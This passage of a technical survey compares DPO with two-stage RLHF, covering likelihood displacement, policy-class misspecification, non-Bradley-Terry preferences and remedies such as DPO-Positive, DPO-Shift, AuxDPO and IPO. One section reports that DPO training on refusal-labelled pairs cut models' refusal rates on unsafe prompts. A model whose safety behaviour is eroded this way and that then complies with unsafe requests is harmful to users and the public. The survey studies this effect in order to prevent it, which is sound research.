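Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a margin to the loss so that training keeps widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses for longer, especially when the reference model gives both a low probability. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat responses, CPO's length-adjusted win rate was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. The difference was much larger when they first damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses: DPO scored between 15.5% and 17.2%, and CPO between 24.3% and 27.6%. None of these experiments includes an RLHF run, so they don't show that DPO and RLHF diverge. They suggest that staying close to a bad reference is a bad objective, which is equally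 a reason to lower β.

### Likelihood displacement

Ranking accuracy compares two responses with each other. The loss is also relative, so it can be the same whether both responses become more probable or both become less probable. In an earlier example, training changed the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses from −122 and −130 to −120 and −135, for a loss of 0.40. Had they changed to −130 and −145, the loss would be the same, but the preferred response would be about 3,000 times less probable than before training.

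*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the loss improves. Several groups had already reported this effect. It differs from the problem Chen and colleagues studied, because the preferred response often remains more probable than the dispreferred one as the probabilities of both fall.

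Training should lower the average log-probability of the preferred responses if developers created the reference model by fine-tuning on them. The average implicit reward under the reference policy is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero before training and negative once the policy changes, so the average log-probability of responses sampled from the reference model must fall. The preferred responses are roughly such a sample.

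This kind of decline can be harmless. In the three-response example, A is better than C, but the optimal policy at β = 1 cuts A from 50% to 36% because B is better still. Whether a decline is harmful depends on which responses gain the lost probability, which the average does not measure.

### Single-token experiments

Razin and colleagues looked for the simplest setting in which displacement does harm. They used one-token answers to prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They first trained each model on the preferred answers with supervised fine-tuning, then with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

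| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
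| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

The preferred answer's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When the two answers had opposite meanings, the lost probability went mostly to other ways of writing the preferred answer. When they had similar meanings, much of it could go to an answer with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it say "Yes".

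At its last layer, a language model represents the text so far as a vector h, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector W. A token's score is the inner product of h and W, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A DPO step moves h in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector, which raises the score of every token whose vector points that way.

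An invented example with two dimensions shows how this can go wrong. Let "Never" have the vector (−3, 0), "No" (−2, 1) and "Yes" (2, 1), where the first number represents agreement and the second how plain the answer is. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from that for "No" gives (1, 1). Moving h by this amount lowers the score of "Never" by 3 and that of "No" by 1, but raises the score of "Yes" by 3. If the three tokens started with probabilities of 15%, 80% and 5%, they end with about 1%, 23% and 77%. By DPO's measure the step succeeded, because it multiplied the odds of "No" against "Never" by about 7. But "Yes" gained most of the probability, because the subtraction cancelled most of the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share and left a direction that points towards "Yes".

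DPO training can make the preferred response less probable, an effect called displacement, because responses share parameters. If each response had its own independent score, a DPO step would raise the preferred response's score, lower the dispreferred one's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged, which would always make the preferred response more probable.

### Similar pairs and lost refusals

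For longer responses, the vectors h that the network computes along the way matter too. Razin and colleagues summarise their effect in the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If S_w is the sum of these vectors over the positions in the preferred response, and S_l the same sum for the dispreferred one, then

CHES = ⟨S_w, S_l⟩ − ‖S_w‖²

where ⟨S_w, S_l⟩ is an inner product and ‖S_w‖ is the length of S_w. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts more displacement.

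The researchers computed the score for every pair in the UltraFeedback dataset and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. The preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. Simpler measures of similarity did not predict these changes, including edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. The experiment is better evidence for the score than the theory, which covers only the immediate effect of a training step and treats the vectors h as if training could adjust each one freely.

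They then examined a case where displacement could do practical harm. They sampled two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts from a model that already refused most of them, labelled refusals as preferred, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

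For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model had chosen between them. Like "No" against "Never", these pairs don't show whether refusing is better than complying, and training on them moved probability away from refusals in general. Training only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal also did damage.

Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is always this harmful. DPO has improved many chat models, and in general instruction following, the lost probability may usually go to equally good responses.

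### Competing explanations

Earlier accounts attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples or between the tokens of long responses, and the initial supervised fine-tuning. Displacement also occurred in the single-token runs, so it doesn't require many examples or long responses. It occurred in base models without the initial fine-tuning too, so the argument about fine-tuning on preferred responses can't be the whole explanation. That argument explains why the average should fall, but not why probability should shift from "No" to "Yes".

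These other factors can still make displacement worse. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training on one pair can also raise the probability of responses with a similar meaning. With many pairs, these effects interfere with one another, which may lower the probability of some preferred responses. This can also happen under Razin and colleagues' theory, most obviously when a preferred response to one prompt is the dispreferred response to another.

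Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, offer an explanation based on the loss. They differentiate it with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and find that its sensitivity to the dispreferred response's probability is π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) times its sensitivity to the preferred one's. If the preferred response has probability 0.1 and the dispreferred one 0.001, the factor is 100. They argue that, as training continues, it mostly suppresses dispreferred responses and loses control over preferred ones, and probability spreads to responses outside the data.

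In an experiment with a small network that chooses among ten responses to four prompts, the preferred responses became more likely at first, then less likely, while two responses that never appeared in the data became more likely. The effect was milder when the network gave the responses in the data a fairly high probability before training.

The gradient at the start of this section shows that the two pushes on log-probabilities are always equal, so the factor of 100 is less important than it looks. It arises because reducing a probability of 0.001 by a given amount is a proportional change 100 times as large as reducing 0.1 by the same amount. To explain why preferred responses become less probable, Yan and colleagues add that the two responses often share tokens and patterns, so this explanation also depends on similarity.

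Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another mechanism, the squeezing effect. When training pushes down an improbable token through a softmax, the other tokens' scores rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the most probable token gains the most. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and a large training step pushes down the last, the new probabilities could be 89%, 10%, 1% and almost zero. The second token loses two-thirds of its probability even though training didn't push it down directly.

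In DPO, this side effect cancels completely when the two responses differ in one token at the same position, because the upward push on the preferred token has the opposite side effect. The geometry of the token vectors, not the squeezing effect, therefore explains the single-token runs. Longer responses soon diverge, so the two pushes apply to different contexts and their side effects no longer cancel. Squeezing may matter more there, particularly when the dispreferred response started out very improbable. It would also fit the endless repetition of "when" in the unweighted method, where the downward push never weakened.

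### Remedies

A simple remedy is to add a supervised term, −log π_θ(y_w|x), to the DPO loss, which directly penalises a fall in the probability of the preferred response. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, this prevented the fall in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate by more than the supervised term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more than that made refusals fall again. The length adjustment was necessary because unadjusted scores tend to be high when the dispreferred response is longer. DPO also worked without displacement on a set of human-labelled responses from various models.

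Filtering has the advantage of leaving the loss unchanged, but it discards at least 85% of a dataset, and the researchers leave open whether it helps in general instruction following.

DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), adds a penalty only when the preferred response falls below its reference probability. Inside the logistic function, it subtracts

βλ max(0, log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_w|x)))

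where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example where the preferred response fell from −122 to −130, the ordinary DPO loss was 0.40. With λ = 5, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 × 8 = 4, and the loss rises to 3.34. Pal and colleagues suspected pairs that differ by only a few edits, although edit distance turned out to be a poor predictor in Razin and colleagues' tests.

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the dispreferred response's implicit reward by a number f between 0 and 1, which weakens the push to lower that response's probability. They proved that, after a single training step, the preferred response's log-probability differs from its value after a DPO step by an amount proportional to 1 − f. The difference is positive if raising the probability of one response in a pair also tends to raise the other's. This was the case for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs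 with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, so lowering the dispreferred response's probability usually lowers the preferred one's too.

The same analysis predicts a drawback, because a smaller f also narrows the gap between the two implicit rewards. The researchers recommend values of f close to 1, which in their experiments recovered much of the lost probability with a slight loss of accuracy on preferences. Their models also scored higher than DPO-trained ones on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

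The supervised term, DPO-Positive and DPO-Shift all give up part of the original derivation. With DPO-Shift, the partition function no longer cancels completely, leaving a term (1 − f) β log Z(x). The other two losses depend directly on the probability of the preferred response. These changes control what DPO leaves unconstrained, but the solution is generally no longer the policy that two-stage RLHF is meant to find. For example, DPO-Positive would penalise the correct fall of response A from 50% to 36%.

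*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty to keep the loss tractable while preventing both probabilities from falling towards zero. *LeanPO* (2025) addresses displacement in models that answer questions about video, and suggests that repetitive footage may worsen it. *ACPO* (2026) addresses it in models that work with images. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for this family of methods. Like Razin and colleagues, it links the problem to pairs whose responses the model can hardly tell apart, but it keeps those pairs. Instead of applying the DPO loss to them, it uses them as comparisons to guide the search for better parameters.

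## When the model cannot represent the optimal policy

The derivation of DPO assumes an unrestricted policy, but a real network can represent only some policies, called its policy class. When the optimal policy is outside this class, DPO and two-stage RLHF can produce different policies, even with unlimited data, perfect optimisation and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

The formula from the derivation, objective = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), shows why. With an accurate reward, RLHF finds the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the optimum π* among those the model can represent, and that divergence is an average over the policy's own responses. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labellers' choices, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. π* is best by both standards if the model can represent it, but otherwise every policy the model can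 represent has some error, and the two methods weight those errors differently.

### A thin surface in the space of rewards

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe the problem geometrically. A reward function assigns a number to each of the m possible prompt-response pairs, so it is a point in m-dimensional space. A model with d parameters has the implicit reward β log(π_θ/π_ref), and varying the parameters traces out a surface of at most d dimensions in that space. Even for a language model with billions of parameters, d is far smaller than m.

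The true reward could still lie on the surface, since human preferences aren't arbitrary lists of numbers. But in some known cases, a language model cannot represent the target. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for some ordinary language models there is a simple pass-or-fail check such that no model that writes token by token can match the distribution of passing responses. The right probability for the first token depends on how many of its continuations would pass, which can be hard to work out even when checking a finished response is easy.

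If the true reward is off the surface, DPO is misspecified, and Gopalan and colleagues proved that it projects the true reward onto the surface. It finds the implicit reward r that minimises

Σ n(y, y′) KL(p*(y ≻ y′) ‖ p_r(y ≻ y′))

where n(y, y′) is the number of times labellers compared the two responses, p* is the true probability of preferring y, and p_r is the probability that r predicts. The sum runs over all pairs and prompts. When the true reward is on the surface, every term can be zero at once, so the counts make no difference as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. When it is off the surface, a better fit on one pair can mean a worse fit on another, and the counts determine the compromise.

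### An example with one parameter

Take the earlier rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for responses A, B and C, but a reference policy that gives each a probability of one third. The model has a single parameter θ, which starts at zero, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to

(e^θ, e^−θ, 1)

A positive θ favours A and a negative one favours B. The implicit reward is equivalent to (βθ, −βθ, 0), so C's reward is always halfway between A's and B's. In the true reward, C is below both. No value of θ can fit all three gaps:

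- A should be 1 above C, which requires βθ = 1.
- A should be 1 below B, which requires βθ = −0.5.
- B should be 2 above C, which requires βθ = −2.

The table shows DPO's results at β = 5 with different mixes of comparisons. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and each policy minimises the loss exactly. The objective is the expected reward minus the KL penalty.

| Policy | θ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | Objective |
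|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all A–C | 0.20 | 0.402, 0.269, 0.329 | 0.940 | 0.87 |
| DPO, 50 A–C, 5 A–B, 5 B–C | 0.08 | 0.360, 0.307, 0.333 | 0.974 | 0.96 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each | −0.09 | 0.305, 0.362, 0.333 | 1.030 | 1.02 |
| DPO, almost all A–B | −0.10 | 0.301, 0.367, 0.332 | 1.035 | 1.02 |
| DPO, almost all B–C | −0.40 | 0.212, 0.472, 0.316 | 1.156 | 0.90 |
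| RLHF with the true reward | −0.11 | 0.297, 0.371, 0.332 | 1.039 | 1.02 |

When most comparisons are between A and C, DPO makes the model worse than it was before training. The labels are correct, since A is better than C, but this model can put A above C only by raising θ, which lowers the probability of B, the best response. More data of the same kind would not help. When most comparisons are between A and B, DPO improves the model. Comparing mostly B with C also moves the policy in the right direction, but too far, and the KL penalty then outweighs the gain in reward.

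Unlike the training effects in the previous section, this failure occurs at the exact minimum of the loss, so a better optimiser would not avoid it. Gopalan and colleagues also ran the 50–5–5 mix with two variants of DPO: DPO-Positive and IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. Both also lowered the expected reward, but by less than DPO did.

### What RLHF does with the same model

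This mistake can't occur in RLHF with an accurate reward. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so its objective is 1.0, and the best available policy must have an objective of at least 1.0. Its expected reward is also at least 1.0, because the penalty is never negative. The same argument works for any policy class that contains the reference policy.

When β is large, the best policy stays close to the reference, and a simple formula approximates it. Near the reference, the expected reward is roughly a straight line in the parameters and the KL divergence is roughly a parabola, so the objective peaks at

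θ* = θ₀ + (1/β) F⁻¹ g

where θ₀ is the starting point, g is the gradient of the expected reward there, and F is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the policy's probabilities change as the parameters change. This is a natural-gradient step, meaning a gradient step that takes distance to be the change in the policy and not the change in the parameters.

In the example, raising θ slightly from zero moves probability from B to A at a rate of one third, so g = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. F is 2/3, so the formula gives θ* = −1/(2β) = −0.1 at β = 5. The expected reward at this θ is 1.035, close to the exact optimum in the table.

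C's reward doesn't appear in this calculation, because a small change in θ leaves C's probability almost unchanged. Adding the same amount to the rewards of A and B makes no difference either. For an unrestricted policy, two rewards have the same optimum only if their difference depends on the prompt alone. For a restricted policy near its starting point, many more rewards share an optimum, namely all those with the same g. The differences between these rewards form a null space, the set of changes to the reward that have no effect on g.

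### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues use this freedom to fix DPO. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an auxiliary variable δ to each response's implicit reward in the loss and trains these variables together with the policy. The variables must stay in the null space, so they don't change which policy is best when they account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent.

In the example, the null space contains every δ that gives A and B the same value. At β = 5, θ = −0.1 gives an implicit reward of (−0.5, 0.5, 0). Adding δ = (1.5, 1.5, 0) produces the true reward, (1, 2, 0). All three comparisons then fit perfectly, so AuxDPO finds θ = −0.1 regardless of how often each pair appears, provided all three do. After training, developers discard δ and keep the policy.

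With a dataset of n pairs there are 2n extra variables, and the constraint becomes a penalty. If the model has more parameters than the dataset has responses, the gradients of the different responses are normally independent. The only δ that satisfies the constraint exactly on the data is then zero, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. For large models the implementation therefore applies the penalty loosely, one batch at a time, and adds a small term that rewards larger values of δ. This is quite different from the method in the three-response example.

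It still did well in tests. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on either MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 difficult questions with ten possible answers each, or UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. For MMLU-Pro, they made each preference pair from a correct and an incorrect answer, and held out a fifth of the data. The table shows the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions each model answered correctly.

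| Method | Trained on MMLU-Pro | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 27.1% |
| IPO | 47.2% | 31.7% |
| DPO-Positive | 48.3% | 32.6% |
| AuxDPO | 52.0% | 39.3% |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered the model's accuracy in some subjects. In history, for example, it fell from 38.1% to 32.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 47.4%. The team also tested how often models with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters ranked the better of two answers higher on MMLU-Pro and RewardBench 2. AuxDPO did best in 11 of 12 comparisons, and IPO did best in the other.

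It is less clear that the theory explains why AuxDPO won. AuxDPO's lead over DPO was particularly large when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small set of added parameters, where a restricted policy class should do the most damage. But its lead was also larger on unfamiliar data (12 points in the table) than on familiar data (5 points), and the theory doesn't cover transfer between datasets. The extra variables may also help by letting the model avoid fitting mislabelled or very hard pairs. The ablations vary the number of trainable parameters but never remove the null-space constraint, so they can't separate these explanations.

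The experiments with language models compare AuxDPO with three baselines on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but they don't include two-stage RLHF, the method whose solution AuxDPO is supposed to approach. AuxDPO needs gradients of the reference model, and in the 8-billion-parameter runs it used about 82 GB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GB for DPO.

Another limitation is that the approximation assumes large β. The proofs guarantee accuracy above some value of β, which depends on the scale of the rewards, without giving that value. In the three-response example at β = 1, the formula gives θ = −0.5 and an expected reward of 1.20, but the exact RLHF optimum is close to θ = −1, with an expected reward of 1.42. DPO's original default was even lower, at β = 0.1.

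### When the reward model is the weaker one

The example so far has given RLHF the true reward, but in practice RLHF has to learn a reward from the same comparisons that DPO uses. If the reward model in the example had the same restriction as the policy, so that C's reward was always halfway between A's and B's, it would learn the same distorted reward as DPO. Reinforcement learning would then produce the same policy as DPO.

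*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers the possible cases, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. It evaluates each method by the KL-regularised objective under the true reward.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the optimum |
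| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
| No, with the same restriction as the policy | No | Both methods give the same result |
| No, with a different restriction | No | Either can be better |

One example covers both lopsided cases. Suppose A and B have a reward of 1 and C has a reward of 0, with the same one-parameter policy as before. The comparisons now pull θ equally in both directions, so DPO leaves it at zero for any β. When β is small, RLHF can do better by moving θ far in either direction, which makes C rare. At β = 0.1, the objective is 0.67 for the uniform policy and 0.89 for the best available one.

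If the reward model is restricted instead of the policy, the same balance makes it score all three responses equally. Reinforcement learning then cannot increase the reward by changing the policy, so it returns the reference policy, while DPO finds the true optimum.

A natural remedy is online DPO, which samples new pairs from the current policy and has them labelled during training. This changes which pairs count most in the projection, but it can't add policies to the class. In one case that Shi and colleagues worked out numerically, online DPO ended at the same inferior policy as ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate the RLHF objective. In another case, where the reward model and the policy had the same restriction, online DPO beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO.

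They then tested the pattern on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when the reward was perfect and the policy was restricted, but worse when the reward model was restricted and the policy was fully trained. Online DPO also did better when both were restricted, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model.

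Shi and colleagues argue that in real systems the optimal policy is usually harder to represent than the reward function. A reward model only has to score complete responses. As the token-level derivation showed, the optimal policy must also reflect the value of every partial response, and that value depends on how the reference model would continue. This may be why a small reward model often works well enough with a much larger policy, as in InstructGPT. However, a reward model with too few parameters or too little data can still be the weaker part.

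### How much data each method needs

A model that could represent the right answer may still fail to find it with limited data. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derived bounds on how far each method falls short of the highest possible expected reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R known features and that the logarithm of the policy is, up to a constant for each prompt, a weighted sum of d_P features. With n comparisons, and leaving out constants and a term for the KL penalty, the shortfalls are about

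√(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO

RLHF has the advantage if the reward needs far fewer features than the policy. If both need d features, DPO's bound is smaller when the number of comparisons n exceeds d/β², which is 100 comparisons per feature at β = 0.1. Nika and colleagues note that large language models usually have fewer comparisons than dimensions (n < d), and conclude that RLHF is better in that case. However, both bounds are then above 1 unless their constants are small, and a bound above 1 is uninformative because rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1.

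Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that isn't a weighted sum of the features. RLHF then has an error that no amount of data removes. DPO can avoid this error if the policy class contains the optimum and developers reduce β as the dataset grows. This agrees with the third row of the table above, although they measure plain expected reward, while Shi and colleagues subtract the KL penalty.

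Shi and colleagues show that a gap can appear even when both models have the same number of parameters and can represent the answer exactly. In their example, a response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of d features. A reward model can use this sparsity to reduce its squared error to about √(k log d/n). The policy also has to account for the value of the second token, which generally depends on all d features, so DPO's error is at least about d/n. With d = 1,000, k = 5 and n = 5,000 comparisons, these values are 0.08 and 0.2, ignoring constants. The guaranteed advantage disappears at around 29,000 comparisons. It also depends on training the reward model with a penalty that favours sparse solutions, which the standard Bradley-Terry loss doesn't include.

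### Limits imposed by training

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that early stopping, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), dropout and limited numerical precision restrict a network's policy, as its architecture does. If developers train for one pass over the data at a fixed learning rate, the policy class is in effect the set of policies the optimiser can reach in that many steps. Hu, He and Wipf prove that DPO and RLHF can have different optima under the same constraint, even if their optima match without it.

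Their test uses three responses and a policy that can represent any distribution over them. They added the same penalty, α times the policy's squared size, to the DPO loss and to the RLHF objective with the true reward. The two methods gave almost identical policies at α = 0, and the distance between the policies grew as α increased. One would expect the same of almost any two loss functions with the same minimum but different shapes, and the result doesn't show which policy is better.

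The argument is a problem for DPO because developers often need these constraints. With only one label per pair, the loss has no finite minimum, so stopping training early helps keep the policy near the reference. But the proof that DPO solves the RLHF problem then no longer applies. Hu and colleagues conclude that the link to RLHF can't fully explain why DPO works, and that researchers should judge the loss by how it behaves under realistic constraints. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) avoids the issue with a loss that isn't derived from RLHF, and argues that constraints therefore can't undermine the derivation. This protects the justification for the loss, but it doesn't guarantee a better model.

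### Very large models

Researchers disagree about how serious the restriction is for large networks. Gopalan argued in a talk, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* (2025), that even models with 7 or 13 billion parameters can't express the variety of possible reward functions. Yang and colleagues, who proposed CPO, assume in their proofs that the model can come close to the optimal policy, and expect the error to be small for networks with many more parameters than necessary.

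These claims are compatible because they concern different sets of responses. Gopalan's count includes every possible response, while Yang and colleagues' assumption covers only the pairs in the dataset. The version of UltraFeedback in the AuxDPO experiments has about 340,000 pairs, so a model with 8 billion parameters has more than 10,000 parameters for each response. It can probably fit almost any set of reward gaps on those pairs. If so, a good fit on one training pair need not ruin the fit on another, as it does in the one-parameter example. What the model does with all other responses depends on how it generalises, and we can learn little about that by counting dimensions.

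A large model can still have a small policy class in practice. Many developers train only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen network. Those who train all the weights typically use a low learning rate and few passes over the data. For the largest models, these choices may restrict the policy more than the number of parameters does.

The evidence from larger models is indirect. Shi and colleagues cite several earlier comparisons as consistent with their theory, including one in which online DPO improved little on ordinary DPO with Pythia 1.4B. Those experiments had other purposes, and differences in data or tuning could produce similar results. A more direct test would keep the prompts, responses and true reward fixed, change only how often each pair appears, and check whether this changes the policy learned by DPO but not the one learned by RLHF with the true reward.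 Gopalan and colleagues ran the DPO half of this test with three responses and one parameter, but not with a language model.

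## When preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model

If labellers' choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, no reward function predicts them correctly, so a larger network doesn't help, even though it can represent more policies. This can happen when labellers all agree, want different things, see no difference between two responses, or click the wrong one. Two-stage RLHF shares most of the resulting faults because its reward model is trained to minimise the same loss.

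### Unanimous preferences

Suppose every labeller prefers response A to response B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that A is preferred is σ(gap), where gap is A's reward minus B's. This probability equals 1 only if the gap is infinite. The optimal policy divides the reference policy's odds of B over A by exp(gap/β), so B gets zero probability however large the KL coefficient β is. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, conclude that the KL penalty becomes weaker as preferences become more deterministic.

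People may rarely all agree, but small samples of their labels are often unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, three labellers will all choose A about half the time. A dataset with one label per pair is always unanimous. The reward gap then stays finite only if a chain of other comparisons leads back from the loser to the winner, as when B sometimes beats C and C sometimes beats A. Datasets with a single pair per prompt contain no such chains.

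Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a policy over three responses on a dataset of three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. DPO converged to always choosing A at every β they tried. DPO also drives the probability of a response that never wins towards zero. Azar and colleagues expect this second effect to be much more common in real data, because many responses appear only once or twice and lose each time.

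The optimal reward gaps are also infinite for a separate reward model trained on such data. In practice, developers regularise reward models, which keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy during reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues suggest that underfitting the reward model in this way makes RLHF more robust than DPO. But developers can also stop DPO early, and if they stop at the same reward gaps, they get the policy that RLHF would ideally reach. RLHF's advantage therefore depends on how developers train reward models. Azar and colleagues don't test this advantage, since their experiments compare only DPO and their own method.

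### Identity preference optimisation

Their method comes from a more general objective, ΨPO:

maximise E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from μ, the distribution that supplied the compared responses, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ(q) is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and Bradley-Terry holds, the first term is the expected reward minus a constant, so this is the usual RLHF objective. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a winning probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the objective, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31.

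Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets Ψ(q) = q. A response's reward is then its average winning probability against μ, which lies between 0 and 1. The optimal policy therefore changes the reference policy's odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/β), however strongly labellers agree.

Azar and colleagues turned this objective into a loss on preference pairs:

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

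h = log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

The target of 1/(2β) is the midpoint between two values. In the derivation, the log-ratio gap h between two responses should equal 1/β if the first one wins and 0 if it loses. Each labelled pair counts twice, once in each order, so h is pulled equally towards 1/β and 0. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so training stops widening the gap once the odds of the preferred response have risen by a factor of about 150.

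With two responses, a uniform reference policy and unanimous labels, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. DPO gives it a probability of 100% at all three values of β.

Because IPO's target is finite, it can reach zero loss on a pair and still leave the dispreferred response more probable, as Chen and colleagues point out in their study of ranking accuracy. This happens when the reference policy favours that response by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability. At β = 0.1 the threshold is only 5, and the reference log-probabilities of two long responses often differ by tens.

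IPO's objective also depends on how the comparison data are collected. A response's average probability of winning depends on the responses it is compared with, so sampling different ones changes the best policy, even with unlimited labels. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives this dependence in closed form. DPO avoids this dependence only when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

### Log-odds that do not add up

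Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds that A beats B equal the difference between their rewards. Around any three responses, these differences cancel:

log-odds(A ≻ B) + log-odds(B ≻ C) + log-odds(C ≻ A) = 0

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the triangle-curl as the average of the square of this sum over randomly drawn triples of responses. The paper proves that if the log-odds are finite, the triangle-curl is zero exactly when Bradley-Terry holds.

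Suppose response A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Each result has log-odds of 1.39. Under the Bradley-Terry model these add, so A must have log-odds of 2.77 against C, or a 94% chance of winning. If A beats C only 80% of the time, the model doesn't fit, because the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 1.39 instead of zero. The order of the responses is still consistent. Labellers who all ranked them A, B, C but clicked the wrong button 20% of the time would produce exactly these figures.

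Cycles violate the condition more severely. If C beat A 80% of the time, the sum would be 4.16. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that three labellers are enough to create a cycle. If their rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, although each labeller is consistent.

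The Bradley-Terry loss still has a minimum when preferences do not fit the model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that this minimum is the closest fit in KL divergence, weighted by how often labellers compare each pair, just as it is for a restricted policy class. In the consistent example, if labellers compare each pair equally often, DPO predicts 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 87% for A over C. If they never compare A with C, DPO fits the other two pairs perfectly and predicts 94% for A over C. In the 80% cycle, the best fit with equal numbers of comparisons gives all three responses the same reward, so DPO returns the reference policy.

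Wills and colleagues bound the excess loss, meaning the amount by which the best available model's loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor:

excess loss ≤ (1/8) × approximation error + (1/24) × triangle-curl

The approximation error reflects the limits of the network and can provably become arbitrarily small as the network grows. The triangle-curl depends only on the preferences. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl, whatever the network.

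The two bounds can be far apart. In the consistent example, with both compared responses drawn uniformly from A, B and C, the triangle-curl is 0.43. The upper bound is 0.018 for an unrestricted model, and the lower bound is 0.0007 at δ = 0.1. The actual excess loss is about 0.012, compared with about 0.13 for the cycle.

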